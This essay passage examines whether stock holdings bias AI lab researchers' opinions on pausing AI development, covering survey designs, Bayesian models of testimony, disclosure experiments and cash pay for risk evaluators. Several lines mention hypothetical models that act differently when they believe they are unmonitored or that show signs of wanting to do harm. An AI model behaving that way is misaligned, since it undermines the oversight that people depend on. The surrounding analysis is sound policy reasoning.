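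The motive Zarkesh describes is identity. Anthropic attracts people who see themselves as altruists, and he found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse. The company justifies staying at the frontier largely by distrusting its rivals, so his own work became harder to defend as he thought better of them. Coxon also told Axios that Anthropic sometimes seemed excessively paranoid about OpenAI and China, which helped it justify pushing ahead. If Zarkesh is right about himself, paying him entirely in cash would not have removed his bias.

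Letters like his come from a selected group, because employees who thought just as hard and decided to stay don't write farewell letters. Suppose a lab has 1,000 employees and the job has biased none of them. Thirty leave in a year because they have come to think the company does harm, and five of them publish a letter. All five letters describe a change of heart, and someone who reads only the letters will conclude that working at the lab biases people's judgement.

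Hindsight can be biased too. Someone who has given up a prestigious job has a reason to believe she was right to leave, and she may find it more comfortable to decide that her old opinion was biased than that she quit over a close call. Zarkesh also spent those three months in hundreds of conversations with journalists, AI safety people and staff at other labs. His view may have shifted because Anthropic influenced him less or because these people influenced him more, and he would probably feel that he was seeing clearly in either case.

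Still, he isn't hostile to Anthropic. He credits it with costly decisions such as delaying its next large training run, and he probably owns vested stock after working there for almost two years. His testimony is more useful than that of Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research until early 2026. In a farewell post quoted by The Decoder, Sharma wrote that he had seen "within myself" how hard it is to let values govern actions, but he didn't name an opinion that had changed.

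The most informative group would be researchers who left their jobs for reasons unrelated to their opinions, such as following a spouse to another city, but nobody has interviewed such a group. If their views on a pause also shifted within a year or two, and their former colleagues' views didn't, selection (people leaving because of their opinions) would be a much weaker explanation.

### Anonymous and named answers

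If lab staff are hiding their opinions, they should support a pause more often in anonymous surveys than in named ones. Joan, for example, would say yes in an anonymous survey and nothing in a named one. A large gap would therefore be good evidence of self-censorship. The absence of a gap wouldn't rule out bias, though, because someone like Piotr, who sincerely opposes a pause, would give the same answer in both.

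Researchers would have to assign half the staff at random to give their names and the other half to answer anonymously, because people who choose anonymity may hold different views or just dislike publicity. For the same reason, the anonymous signatures on the "Pacing the Frontier" letter can't settle the matter. Researchers would also need to convince people in small teams that a manager couldn't work out who had said what.

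An old survey method helps when employees worry that a manager will see their answers. Each person is asked whether they support a pause and tosses a coin in private. They say yes if it lands heads and answer truthfully if it lands tails. Of 200 people, about 100 will say yes because of the coin. If 140 say yes in total, about 40 of the other 100 support a pause, or 40%. A manager who saw one employee's yes would learn very little. However, the method makes the estimate less precise, and with 200 people it could easily be off by 13 points in either direction.

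Schuett and colleagues kept their respondents anonymous, so fear of a manager is unlikely to explain the lab staff's lower score on pausing, though sincere bias still could. However, the survey had no named respondents to compare with the anonymous ones.

### Staff with more and less equity

Senior staff at AI developers usually own the most stock, so if shares distort judgement, they should be the least willing to pause. Yet according to Nolan, Samuel Marks, who leads a team at Anthropic that works on overseeing AI systems, wrote of AI developers' staff that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". Senior staff also know more about the newest models, and many joined early because they were worried. Large holdings could still be making them more reluctant to stop, since people can be concerned about the danger without supporting a pause.

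A fairer comparison would use differences in wealth that come from luck. Private investors valued Anthropic at $380 billion in February 2026 and at $965 billion in May. Suppose two similar researchers each received $1 million of stock, one in April at the old valuation and the other in June at the new one. By December 3, the April hire's stock would have been worth about $5.2 million and the June hire's about $2.1 million. Their opinions would not have caused that difference. If April hires were clearly less favourable to a pause than June hires, the shares would be a likely reason.

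The two groups might still differ a little, because a company about to have a record listing may attract people who care more about money. That would make the June hires less willing to pause, which would hide some of the effect of the shares. Only Anthropic has the data to make this comparison, and it hasn't published one.

### Conditions that move

Many researchers who oppose a pause today say they would support one under certain conditions. Holden Karnofsky said he would want to stop if a model could do unlimited harm and showed concrete signs of wanting to. If an incentive is influencing researchers' views, they will probably make conditions like this harder to meet as AI systems get closer to meeting them.

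Zarkesh describes such a drift in Anthropic's strategy. At first, the company was unsure whether it should work on more capable models at all. Then it planned to stay near the frontier without speeding up its advance, and later it came to see pushing towards self-improving AI as desirable. Each step may have had a good reason, since the company was learning what its rivals would do.

The direction of a researcher's revisions can distinguish honest learning from drift toward her incentives. If she expects to relax her condition for continuing AI development next year, she already has reason to relax it now. Revisions that come from honest learning should therefore be hard to predict, with some making her condition stricter and others looser. If ten revisions were independent and equally likely to go either way, the chance that all ten would favour continuing would be 1 in 1,024. But revisions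 are seldom independent. If ten colleagues relax their conditions after the same news from China, their changes amount to little more than one piece of evidence.

The test also needs conditions that are precise enough to fail. According to Axios, Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI wrote in September that no lab could responsibly keep scaling at full speed "for much longer". On August 28, OpenAI had started training a model much more powerful than its latest release. If Pachocki is still saying that scaling can't responsibly continue much longer after several more such models, a critic will have a fair objection, but he gave no date that would make it decisive. A pledge proposed online would be easier to check. Researchers who sign it would stop working on AI capabilities for a set number of months once enough people at all the frontier labs have signed.

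Pause advocates can take this test too. An advocate should be able to name the safety results that would make her support ending a pause, and observers could check whether she demands more each time researchers produce them.

### One standard of evidence for both conclusions

An experiment could catch someone who, like Piotr, looks for flaws only in the case for a pause. Researchers would write two versions of a report on a method for detecting secret training runs. The versions would be identical except that the method finds nine runs out of ten in one and only one out of ten in the other. Each participant would read one version, chosen at random, and rate how sound the method is. If lab staff trusted the method less when it made a pause look feasible, they would be applying a double standard.

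A double standard among lab staff wouldn't prove that their shares were responsible. Someone with good reasons to think that enforcing a pause is hopeless should be somewhat suspicious of a study that finds it easy, just as a physicist should be suspicious of a reported perpetual motion machine. The experiment would need a second group with the same prior opinion and no ties to a lab. If the lab staff's double standard was much larger than this group's, their ties to the lab would be a better explanation than their opinion.

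Zarkesh's letter suggests a test in which selection matters less. OpenAI has published its models' perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, and Zarkesh sees this as a step towards a shared rule for pacing. He also says that OpenAI may expect a rule based on perplexity to favour it, and that there will be reasonable arguments against any rule. An investigator could therefore describe a pacing rule that favours OpenAI and one that favours Anthropic, and ask staff at both labs which is technically better. Both groups face the same danger from AI, and hardly anyone chooses an employer because of an opinion about perplexity. If each group preferred the rule that favoured its own lab, the labs' interests would be a likely cause. The main confounder is familiarity, since people tend to trust the measures they use every day. The test also couldn't separate the effect of money from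 that of loyalty to the lab.

### The best feasible study

The strongest study would assign jobs at random, and something close to that is possible at the start of a career. Many junior safety researchers go through fellowships that place them with a mentor at a lab, a university or a nonprofit. When two applicants suit a lab place and a nonprofit place equally well, the organisers could decide by coin toss who goes where. They would ask both applicants for their views on pausing AI development before the toss and every six months afterwards, including those who change jobs or leave the field.

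The investigators would have to ask separately about a unilateral pause, a coordinated pause that lets rivals catch up, and a coordinated pause that doesn't, because a lab's shareholders have different interests in each. They should publish their questions and predictions in advance, and collect answers under code numbers so that they can follow each person over time without identifying anyone to an employer.

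Finding enough participants would be difficult. Suppose a lab placement reduced support for a coordinated pause from 50% to 42%, a shift as large as the one Moore and colleagues found among auditors. A study that asked people only once would need about 600 in each group to detect that shift reliably. Asking everyone beforehand as well could reduce this to about 220 in each group, if people's first answers closely predicted their later ones. At the interview study's 14% response rate, the organisers would have to invite more than 3,000 people to get 440. At the 55% rate that Schuett and colleagues achieved, 800 invitations would be enough, but the fellowships would still take several years to place that many people.

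The study would measure the influence of colleagues, mentors and career prospects, since fellows rarely receive equity. Measuring the influence of shares would require a lab to let outsiders survey its staff and match the answers to hiring dates and the size of each person's holding. The lab would also have to promise not to look at individual answers. A funder with no side in the dispute should pay for the research, but such funders are hard to find. AI safety fellowships, for example, paid for both of Field's studies.

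## How far to discount a view because of the speaker's interest

Until someone pays for such a study, readers have to decide how much weight to give a lab researcher's opinion without knowing whether her shares have affected it. She can object that her shares are irrelevant and that her critics should answer her arguments. Logic textbooks have long taught something similar, listing attacks on the speaker as a fallacy called *ad hominem*, Latin for "against the person".

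### When pointing to a motive is a fallacy

In *Formalization of the ad hominem argumentation scheme*, Walton (2010) discusses a parent who tells her child not to smoke because smoking is unhealthy. The child replies that the parent smokes too. If he concludes that her argument is worthless, he commits the ad hominem fallacy, since she could support it with medical evidence. But he can reasonably doubt her sincerity. Walton would therefore ask whether the parent's argument depends on her credibility, and whether the child concludes that she is less credible or that she is wrong.

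Critics of lab researchers complain that the researchers' words match their interests too well. Krabbe and Walton (1993), in *It's All Very Well for You to Talk!*, treat this as a separate kind of attack from the child's complaint that his mother's words don't match her actions. In their example, Wilma argues that reports exaggerate the problem of acid rain and that fixing it would cost too much. Bob points out that she is on the board of a coal company. Krabbe and Walton think that Bob's point is useful, especially if Wilma hadn't disclosed her board seat, but that listeners can easily mistake it for a refutation.

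Bob could attack Wilma whichever side she took. If she said that acid rain was a serious problem, he could ask why she worked for a company that caused it. Lab researchers are in the same position, since a critic can attribute their view to their shares if they oppose a pause and call them hypocrites if they support one. Krabbe and Walton would let Wilma answer the charge, for instance by citing an independent investigation that agrees with her. A lab researcher could cite an analysis of enforcement by people who own no AI shares. A critic who would accept no such answer has stopped discussing the pause.

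### Arguments and testimony

The objection that it is a fallacy to discount a view because of the speaker's interest holds for arguments but not for testimony. Readers can check an argument's premises and conclusion no matter who wrote it. With testimony, they have to rely on the speaker's word, so its weight depends on how likely she would be to say the same thing if it were false.

Many real arguments rely partly on testimony, because speakers ask their audience to take a premise on trust. Bondy (2016), in *Bias in Legitimate Ad Hominem Arguments*, explains that listeners may reasonably doubt such a premise if the speaker has a vested interest and they know nothing else about the premise. He doubts that a speaker's interest could ever count against the step from the premises to the conclusion.

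Critics sometimes phrase the accusation as an explanation: "You just believe that because you own the shares." *You just believe that because* (White 2010) begins with a harmless explanation of the same form. White believes that Tom's baby is a boy because he remembers that the baby's name is Owen. The memory both causes and justifies his belief, since Owen is usually a boy's name. Shares could cause a researcher to oppose a pause, but they couldn't justify her opposition, because she would own them whether or not pausing was a good idea. She may still have good reasons for her view. Her testimony is weaker evidence to the extent that the shares would have led her to the same opinion even if it were false, but they don't change how good her arguments are.

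A researcher might ask herself the same question about her shares. Some philosophers think she can keep her confidence as long as she has met her own standards of reasoning, but Piotr would sincerely say that he had met his. She would do better to have someone with no stake go through her reasons, as Hanna did.

The debate over pausing contains claims of both kinds.

| Claim | Who can check it |
|---|---|
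| Labs that agree among themselves to stop may be breaking antitrust law | Any competition lawyer |
| A secret training run is harder to detect than a missile silo | Outside specialists in computing and arms control |
| A pause could let less careful developers catch up | Anyone can follow the reasoning, but judging who is careless takes some inside knowledge |
| A lab's unreleased model has shown no sign of wanting to do harm | The lab's staff and any outsiders it lets in |
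| Safety research at a frontier lab does more good than campaigning | Nobody can check it directly, so it rests largely on the speaker's judgement |

Whether a claim serves as argument or testimony depends on whether the reader can assess it. Goldman (2001), in *Experts*, calls a statement esoteric if a novice cannot judge whether it is true. A specialist can check a paper on detecting secret training runs, but most legislators have to trust somebody's opinion of it. Goldman suggests that a novice can still learn something by watching experts debate. If one of them answers every objection and the other leaves several unanswered, the first probably knows more, although a practised debater can give the same impression.

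A researcher's interest can also affect which arguments she publishes. Suppose she knows three good arguments against a pause and four good ones in favour, and writes only about the three against. Readers could check everything she wrote and still be misled about the balance of arguments. Her interest is therefore a reason to look for arguments she may have left out, but not to reject the ones she gave.

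### If some experts would oppose a pause regardless

Invented numbers can show how much weight testimony should lose. Suppose that an expert with no stake opposes a pause with probability 0.8 if pausing is a bad idea and 0.3 if it is a good one. Her opposition is 0.8 ÷ 0.3, or about 2.7, times as likely if pausing is a bad idea. This likelihood ratio measures the weight of her opinion as evidence. A reader who started with even odds should now put the odds that pausing is a bad idea at 2.7 to 1, a probability of 73%.

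Now suppose that another expert owns shares, and that there is a 40% chance that they would make her oppose a pause whatever the evidence. Otherwise, she judges exactly as her colleague does. The probability that she opposes a pause is:

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.88 if pausing is a bad idea

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 0.58 if pausing is a good idea

The ratio falls to 0.88 ÷ 0.58, or about 1.5, and the reader ends up at 60%. The discount has removed more than half of the expert's effect on the reader, but her opposition still counts against a pause. In this model, the ratio can't fall below 1 however likely the bias is, so a critic is mistaken to take a lab researcher's opposition as a sign that pausing must be wise. A researcher's opposition to a particular bill may be a sign that the bill would slow her company down, but that doesn't show that the bill is good.

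If the expert with shares supports a pause, her view needs no discount. The probability that she supports one is 0.6 × 0.7 = 0.42 if pausing is a good idea and 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12 if it is a bad one. The ratio is 3.5, the same as for an expert with no stake (0.7 ÷ 0.2). Her support shows that the bias didn't control her, so it counts the same as an ordinary expert's, with no extra credit for speaking against her interest.

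The same calculation applies to a pause campaigner. If there is a 40% chance that she would support a pause regardless, the weight of her support falls from 3.5 to 1.6. A reader who heard from both her and the shareholder who opposes a pause would finish at 51% in favour of pausing, almost exactly where he began.

### If an interest raises the standard of proof

Evidence could persuade Piotr to stop opposing a pause, but it would have to be stronger because his reading is one-sided.

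Suppose that each expert sums up everything she has read in a single score. The scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, centred on +1 if pausing is a good idea and on −1 if it is a bad one. An expert with no stake supports a pause if her score is above 0. She therefore supports it 84% of the time if pausing is a good idea and 16% of the time if it is a bad one, a ratio of 5.3. By symmetry, her opposition is equally strong evidence that pausing is a bad idea.

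An expert with shares supports a pause only if her score is above 1. She does so 50% of the time if a pause is a good idea and 2.3% of the time if it is a bad one, a likelihood ratio of 22. Her support would therefore move a reader from even odds to 96% confidence that a pause is a good idea, compared with 84% for the expert with no stake. Her opposition has a likelihood ratio of only 1.95, because she would oppose a pause half the time even if it were a good idea.

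| How the bias works | Opposition, no stake | Opposition, with shares | Support, no stake | Support, with shares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% chance of opposing a pause regardless | 2.7 | 1.5 | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Needs stronger evidence to support a pause | 5.3 | 1.95 | 5.3 | 22 |

Both kinds of bias reduce the weight of a shareholder's opposition to a pause. But a statement against interest, meaning one that would harm the speaker's interests if people believed or acted on it, gains weight only if the bias works by raising the speaker's standard of proof for unwelcome conclusions. Kunda's account of motivated reasoning supports this version, because it holds that strong enough evidence can overcome a wish. If she is right, a warning like Jacob Coxon's deserves more weight than the same warning from an academic.

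The extra weight is justified only if the speaker needed more evidence than an outsider to reach her view, though. Someone who had feared AI for ten years before she joined a lab may have needed no more than an outsider, or even less. The statement also has to go against her interest, and the employees who signed the pacing letter gave up little by signing it.

### When ten colleagues agree

Opposition to a pause from ten shareholders would be strong evidence if each independently had a 40% chance of opposing it regardless. A reader could then multiply their ten likelihood ratios of 1.517 to get about 65, which would move him from even odds to 98%.

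But colleagues at a lab own the same stock, hear the same talks from the chief executive and have lunch together. Suppose instead that there is a 40% chance that one shared bias controls all ten, and a 60% chance that it controls none of them. The probability that all ten oppose a pause is:

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.8¹⁰ = 0.464 if pausing is a bad idea

0.4 + 0.6 × 0.3¹⁰ = 0.400 if pausing is a good idea

The ratio is now 1.16, so the ten together carry less weight than one alone. Even if pausing were a bad idea, ten unbiased experts would all oppose it only 11% of the time, so when all ten do, the most likely explanation is the shared bias. In this model, two opponents carry the most weight, with a ratio of 1.7, and each additional opponent beyond that lowers it. If five of the ten worked at one lab and five at another, and each lab had an independent chance of a shared bias, the ratio would be 2.2.

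If nine of the ten colleagues oppose a pause and one supports it, the shared bias can't be present, and the ratio rises to almost 2,000 against a pause. Neither 1.16 nor 2,000 is realistic, because a real bias affects some people and not others, and unbiased experts who have read the same papers will agree more often than the model assumes. But open disagreement inside a lab makes the majority's opinion more credible.

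Goldman's general rule is that a second expert's opinion adds evidence only if she is more likely to agree with the first expert when the first is right than when the first is wrong. If a junior researcher adopts her team leader's opinion 80% of the time, whether or not it is correct, the ratio of those two probabilities is 0.8 ÷ 0.8 = 1, and her agreement gives a reader no new evidence. The same is true of a volunteer who takes her opinions from the founder of a pause group.

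Coady, in *When experts disagree*, replies that this principle is not true in general. It might fail, for example, if the junior researcher is good at choosing whom to follow, because her choice would then be evidence that the leader is reliable. This would matter little at a lab where the company assigns employees their team leaders.

### What a biased adviser can credibly convey

The experts discussed so far believed what they said. An adviser may also shade her advice on purpose, and an audience that expects this will adjust for it. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that a biased adviser who knows the truth can't credibly report it exactly, and can only convey which of several ranges it falls in.

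Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, teaches a simple version of the model that fits the pause debate well. Suppose AI development can safely continue for between zero and ten years before a pause becomes necessary. A legislator thinks every length of time in that range is equally likely, while an adviser from a lab knows the correct length. The legislator wants to allow exactly that long. The adviser wants one more year, and both of them know this.

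The legislator can't believe exact figures, because if he did, the adviser would add a year to each. But she can credibly tell him "soon" if the right time is less than three years away and "later" if it is more. He then chooses the middle of the range she indicates, which is 1.5 years for "soon" and 6.5 years for "later". If the right time is exactly three years away, the adviser wants four, which is 2.5 years from either choice, so she doesn't mind which message she sends. She has no reason to lie in the other cases either, because "soon" suits her better if the right time is less than three years away and "later" suits her better if it is more.

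On a scale from 0 to 1, if the adviser's bias is *b*, the boundary between the two messages is:

½ − 2*b*

In this example, *b* is 0.1, which puts the boundary at 0.3, or three years. If the adviser wanted 2.5 years more than the legislator did, the boundary would fall to zero and nothing she said would help him. A bias of half a year would allow three messages instead of two. The loss of detail hurts the adviser too, since on average both would be happier with the result if he could believe more of what she said.

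As with the raised standard of proof, the adviser's words are more informative when they go against her interest. The unwelcome message, "soon", narrows the answer to a range of three years, while "later" narrows it only to a range of seven.

A biased adviser can be especially useful on questions where she has no preference. In one of Wolitzky's examples, a seller has two goods and doesn't care which one a customer buys, as long as he buys one. She can credibly tell him which is better, and this raises the chance of a sale from 1/2 to 2/3. Similarly, a lab researcher who would lose equally under two schemes for enforcing a pause could credibly say which is harder to evade, even if legislators ignored her opinion of pausing.

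These results assume that the legislator and the adviser both know how biased the adviser is. They describe a lobbyist better than they describe Piotr, who isn't deliberately slanting what he says.

### Nobody knows the rate of bias

The 40% chance of bias was invented, and studies of other professions don't yield a single better number. Moore's two groups of auditors differed by about as much as they would if about 10% of those working for the company would have approved its accounts regardless. Goldman cites a study of research on cancer drugs in which 38% of reports with nonprofit sponsors had unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those with company sponsors. If bias explained the whole difference, it would have eliminated 87% of the unfavourable conclusions that company-sponsored reports would otherwise have reached, but companies may also have sponsored better drugs.

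| Chance that an expert would oppose a pause regardless | Weight of her opposition | Where a reader at 50% ends up |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2.7 | 73% |
| 10% | 2.2 | 69% |
| 40% | 1.5 | 60% |
| 87% | 1.07 | 52% |

A reader who thinks that rates of 10% and 70% are equally likely can use the average, 40%, to judge a single expert's opposition to a pause. This doesn't work for a group, because a high rate for one expert probably means a high rate for all of them. With the same uncertainty, ten shareholders who all oppose a pause have a combined ratio of about 7, compared with 65 if the reader were sure the rate was 40%.

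### Discounts can be biased too

A reader who estimates each speaker's chance of bias can pick estimates that favor the view he already prefers. Suppose that a lab researcher opposes a pause, a campaigner supports one, and two readers each start with a 50% estimate that pausing is a good idea. The reader who likes the idea might assume a 70% chance of bias for the researcher and 10% for the campaigner, and would raise his estimate to 69%. The reader who dislikes it could swap the two rates and arrive at 35%. To guard against this, a reader could set the rates before learning what each speaker thinks, using only the size and kind of each speaker's stake.

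Yap argues in *Ad Hominem Fallacies, Bias, and Testimony* that unconscious biases can make a personal attack seem effective even to people who recognise that it is irrelevant. A reader could check a lab researcher's argument, find nothing wrong with it, and still feel unconvinced because she is rich. Bondy points out that unjustified biases can also work in a speaker's favour, as when people trust a well-dressed man behind a podium more than they should. Readers may therefore apply too small a discount to the views of a famous scientist who owns a lot of stock.

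### Expertise against independence

Lab researchers see new models months before the public does, and some have watched safety measures fail. A reader who listened only to people with no stake would miss much of the best-informed testimony.

An insider's knowledge can make up for some bias. Suppose an unbiased insider would oppose a pause with probability 0.95 if it was a bad idea and 0.1 if it was a good one. Her opposition would then be 9.5 times as likely if the pause was a bad idea as if it was a good one, compared with 2.7 times for the ordinary expert. If there is also a 40% chance that she would oppose a pause regardless, her ratio falls to 0.97 ÷ 0.46, or 2.1, and the ordinary expert's opposition becomes stronger evidence than hers. Her opposition would be the stronger evidence only if her chance of bias were below about 29%.

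More knowledge would add little weight to the insider's opposition to a pause. Even if she never made an honest mistake, her bias would lead her to oppose a good pause 40% of the time, so the ratio for her opposition could not exceed 1 ÷ 0.4 = 2.5. As things stand, her support for a pause would have a ratio of 18, about five times that of an expert with no stake, because she knows more and her support would show that bias hadn't determined her view.

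An insider's advantage also depends on the question. She may be one of a few hundred people who know how an unreleased model behaves when its inputs suggest that nobody is monitoring it, and a reader who dismissed her account would have little other evidence. But she probably knows less about whether China and the United States would keep to an agreement to pause than an arms control scholar who has never owned shares in an AI company.

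## Disclosure, cash pay and other remedies

Readers can't remove a researcher's interest, so they discount the researcher's opinion. Labs and lawmakers can sometimes remove the interest or limit the harm it does, but a remedy for one problem may do nothing for another. Piotr's shares bias his judgement, Joan's keep her quiet, and Hanna's make outsiders distrust her opinion even though it is sound.

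### What a disclosure should contain

Disclosure is the easiest remedy, and it mainly addresses distrust. A note that the writer "works at Anthropic and owns stock" is nearly useless, because the stock could be worth $50,000 or $50 million. A researcher who has written an article against a pause could more usefully disclose that she holds 40,000 vested shares and another 20,000 that vest by March 2028, and that she has made a binding pledge to give away half of the vested ones. She could add that her husband works at OpenAI, and that Anthropic read the article and asked her to cut a paragraph about an unreleased model.

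At the December 3 price, a reader can work out that she expects to keep about $4.8 million of stock and would lose the unvested half if Anthropic fired her. The reader also knows that something is missing from the article. She gives up some privacy by letting strangers learn how rich she is. Few people in this dispute disclose so much, though Holden Karnofsky said in 2023 that he regularly opened meetings by mentioning his marriage to Anthropic's president.

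### The coin-jar experiment

Disclosure can also backfire. Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), in *The Dirt on Coming Clean*, tested it with a guessing game about jars of coins, which Cain's dissertation of the same title describes in detail. The researchers randomly assigned 147 students to be advisers or estimators. Advisers examined each of six jars closely and knew that it held between $10 and $30. Estimators saw each jar for about ten seconds from three feet away, read an adviser's suggestion and guessed the value. They earned up to $5 for accuracy.

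In one experiment, estimators guessed how much money was in jars, which held $18.16 on average, after reading an adviser's suggestion. Some advisers earned more when the estimator was accurate. The rest had a conflict of interest, since they earned up to $5.50 if the estimator guessed too high. Half of the estimators with conflicted advisers read a note in large bold type, directly under the suggestion, explaining how the adviser earned money. Advisers also gave a private estimate and earned a bonus if it was accurate.

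| Average | No conflict | Undisclosed conflict | Disclosed conflict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adviser's private estimate | $15.62 | $16.79 | $16.95 |
| Adviser's suggestion | $16.48 | $20.16 | $24.16 |
| Estimator's guess | $14.21 | $16.81 | $18.14 |
| Size of estimator's error | $5.25 | $5.14 | $6.69 |
| Estimator's earnings per round | $1.64 | $1.59 | $1.25 |
| Adviser's earnings per round | $1.69 | $1.50 | $1.86 |

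Disclosure raised the average suggestion by $4, but the gap between suggestion and guess grew by only about $2.50. The estimators' errors increased significantly. The changes in earnings narrowly missed the usual threshold for significance.

Cain and colleagues suggest two reasons why advisers exaggerated more. The advisers may have expected estimators to discount the advice and inflated it to compensate, or they may have felt free to mislead someone who had been warned, which the researchers call moral licensing.

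Students in the jar experiment tended to guess too low, so inflated advice sometimes moved their guesses closer to the truth. To address this weakness, Cain ran a second study in which 261 people guessed the sale prices of four houses in Pittsburgh. The houses had sold for about $190,000 on average. Advisers with no conflict suggested about $204,000, those with an undisclosed conflict $236,000, and those who had to write out a disclosure by hand $255,000. This time estimators discounted the disclosed advice significantly. They still earned less than estimators who received no warning (Loewenstein, Cain and Sah, 2011, *The Limits of Transparency*).

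Listeners find it hard to ignore a number even when they know someone chose it to mislead them. In another of Cain's studies, 112 students saw a suggested answer that was 50% too high or too low before answering questions such as how many people live in the United States. Telling them that the person suggesting the answer wanted them to answer too high, or too low, made no significant difference to their answers.

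Disclosing a conflict of interest can make bad advice harder to refuse. Loewenstein and colleagues describe an experiment in which advisers recommended one of two prize draws, and some would profit if the other person chose the worse one. When these advisers recommended the worse draw, 52% of people followed the advice if they didn't know about the conflict, and 81% did if the adviser disclosed it. People who were told of the conflict trusted the advice less, but felt awkward about implying that the adviser was corrupt. They felt less pressure when an outside source revealed the conflict privately, or when they could choose out of the adviser's sight. A legislative committee could therefore have its own staff circulate each witness's interests before a hearing on a pause.

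### Later studies of disclosure

Disclosure worked better in some later experiments. *Do Conflict of Interest Disclosures Facilitate Public Trust?* (Cain and Banker, 2020) reviews three of them. Koch and Schmidt found that it reduced bias when listeners got feedback and advisers could build reputations. Church and Kuang found that it helped when listeners could punish bad advice, and Sah found that it helped where a profession has a strong norm of putting clients first.

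Cain and Banker reply that these experiments made it unrealistically easy to catch advisers lying. In Koch and Schmidt's game, for example, advisers knew a narrow range that contained the true value, and many gave figures outside it. Cain is defending his own earlier work, but the objection is a good one, and it applies more strongly to AI. Legislators aren't told afterward whether a pause would have helped, as players are told the true value at the end of a round, and someone like Piotr isn't lying.

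In *Keeping a Clean Reputation*, which also used coin jars, Deck and Tracy argue that compulsory disclosure may be unnecessary when advisers compete for clients. Lab researchers have reputations too, but a lab is unlikely to replace a researcher for being too optimistic about its safety.

Disclosure worked better when people also heard from a second adviser with no conflict. Loewenstein and colleagues found that this required four conditions: listeners knew that one adviser was biased, knew that the other wasn't, received both pieces of advice together, and could see that the biased advice was slanted. A newspaper could meet the first three by printing a shareholder's view of a pause beside that of an arms control scholar. The fourth is harder to meet, because a slanted opinion about a pause looks much like an honest one.

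Disclosure may help mainly by changing the behavior of the people who have to disclose. Loewenstein and colleagues note that when public warnings about health and safety help, it is usually because they change the behavior of those who must issue them. A researcher who had to list her holdings under every article might sell some of them.

### Paying risk evaluators in cash

In 2024, Adam Scholl proposed that AI companies pay their risk evaluators in cash rather than equity. He argued that nearly everyone whose job was to warn of danger risked losing huge sums by doing so, because their equity would probably fall in value if the company stopped building and releasing models. His proposal is meant to reduce bias, and it would also give outsiders one less reason to distrust the evaluators. But it would not remove evaluators' loyalty to their employer. In Moore's experiments, advisers paid a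 flat fee still favoured their clients.

One objection to cash pay in the online discussion was the expense. A commenter said mid-level researchers and engineers earn $800,000 to $900,000 a year, about two-thirds of it in equity, so paying 1,000 of them entirely in cash would take an extra $600 million a year. Others answered that only a small fraction of staff evaluate risks, and that a successful lab could raise the money. On the same figures, paying 50 evaluators in cash would take about an extra $30 million a year. Anthropic sold about $94 billion of shares in its listing, so cost is no longer much of an obstacle there.

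Evaluators might lose more if they were paid in cash. Anthropic stock granted in April 2026 was worth about five times as much by December 3, and a researcher who took cash would have missed that gain. Carlsmith worried that if safety jobs paid substantially less, researchers who care about both safety and money would choose to make models more capable instead.

Deciding who counts as an evaluator is also hard. Safety staff who test models for dangers do, and so do the executives who decide whether to release those models, although the founders already own billions of dollars of stock. One commenter wanted to include all technical and policy staff. Another said the company would have to define who makes these decisions and how much input it accepts from everyone else. A third thought labs should define this anyway, but conceded that a separate pay scheme would make it harder to move into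 or out of the role.

One commenter objected to cash pay on the grounds that when an evaluator with equity sounds the alarm, her colleagues can see that she is losing money along with them, and may be readier to listen. He still favoured cash. Someone replied that a company has a broken system for managing risk if it judges a warning by how much money the evaluator lost by giving it. The commenter agreed, but expected labs to have broken systems.

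In the model of a raised standard of proof, this trade-off can be quantified with the same figures as before. An evaluator with no stake would warn about 84% of dangerous AI models, and one with shares would warn about 50%. The shareholder's warning is stronger evidence, but she misses half of the dangerous models. If the company heeds all of her warnings, she stops more dangerous models than an evaluator paid in cash only if the company would ignore more than about 40% of his warnings, in which case it needs more than a change in how it pays evaluators.

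Participants also suggested that evaluators could work unpaid and collect a huge prize if they were later proved right, though this would exclude anyone without savings. Another suggestion was for staff to hold "windfall equity" that pays out only if AI turns out to be safe and hugely beneficial.

No frontier lab appears to have announced that it pays its own risk evaluators only in cash. But Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) includes, among its conditions for independence, that outside evaluators shouldn't hold equity in the company they assess.

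### Giving shares away or selling them

An irrevocable donation removes a researcher's personal gain, but if the charity keeps the shares, she still has an altruistic reason to want their price to rise. If the charity sells them at once, the gift no longer depends on the share price, although she may still want the price to rise so that her colleagues can donate more. The Anthropic employee who defended his equity had considered irrevocably committing all of it. He thought the main benefit would be that outsiders could point to one employee who plainly wasn't biased in this way.

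Selling shares also removes the altruistic stake in them, and the researcher keeps the money. But Anthropic's lock-up still limits how much most employees can sell, and selling can reduce a shareholder's influence. Karnofsky said in 2024 that his wife didn't plan to sell all her equity, partly because it carried important voting rights. A safety-minded founder who sold all their shares might hand control of the lab to someone less worried about safety. Nobody has tested whether researchers become more willing to pause after they give away or sell their shares.

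### Protecting people who speak or quit

Savings that don't depend on the company help reduce self-censorship. A researcher with two years' living costs in the bank could sign a petition without fearing for her rent. Carlsmith planned his finances with this in mind. Building up those savings requires living below one's means, and they do little for someone who has already persuaded herself that a pause is a mistake.

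Carlsmith also negotiated freedom to publish. He may write what he likes about AI if he makes clear that he speaks for himself. The exception is writing about his own work at Anthropic, which needs the company's approval. He keeps the communications team informally updated. He said that if he couldn't publish roughly what he wanted, he would treat this as a strong reason to leave.

The agreement gives Anthropic less control over its message and could bring bad publicity. Its weakness is that Carlsmith needs approval on the subjects he knows best, where his readers also depend on him most. He also expected informal pressure and confidential information to limit what he could say. A well-known philosopher can negotiate such terms before accepting a job, but a junior researcher probably can't, so a clause in every employment contract would do more good.

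California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, bars retaliation against staff responsible for assessing or managing the risk of critical safety incidents if they report a catastrophic danger or a breach of the law to the authorities or to certain people inside the company. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal channel for such reports. The law could protect an evaluator who reports that her employer hid a dangerous test result, but not Joan, who has no violation to report and only wants to say that a pause is good policy.

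### Decision-makers without stock

Recusal means people with a conflict stay out of the decision. It works well when conflicts are rare, but if a lab excluded every shareholder from deciding whether to release a model, it would have almost nobody left to decide.

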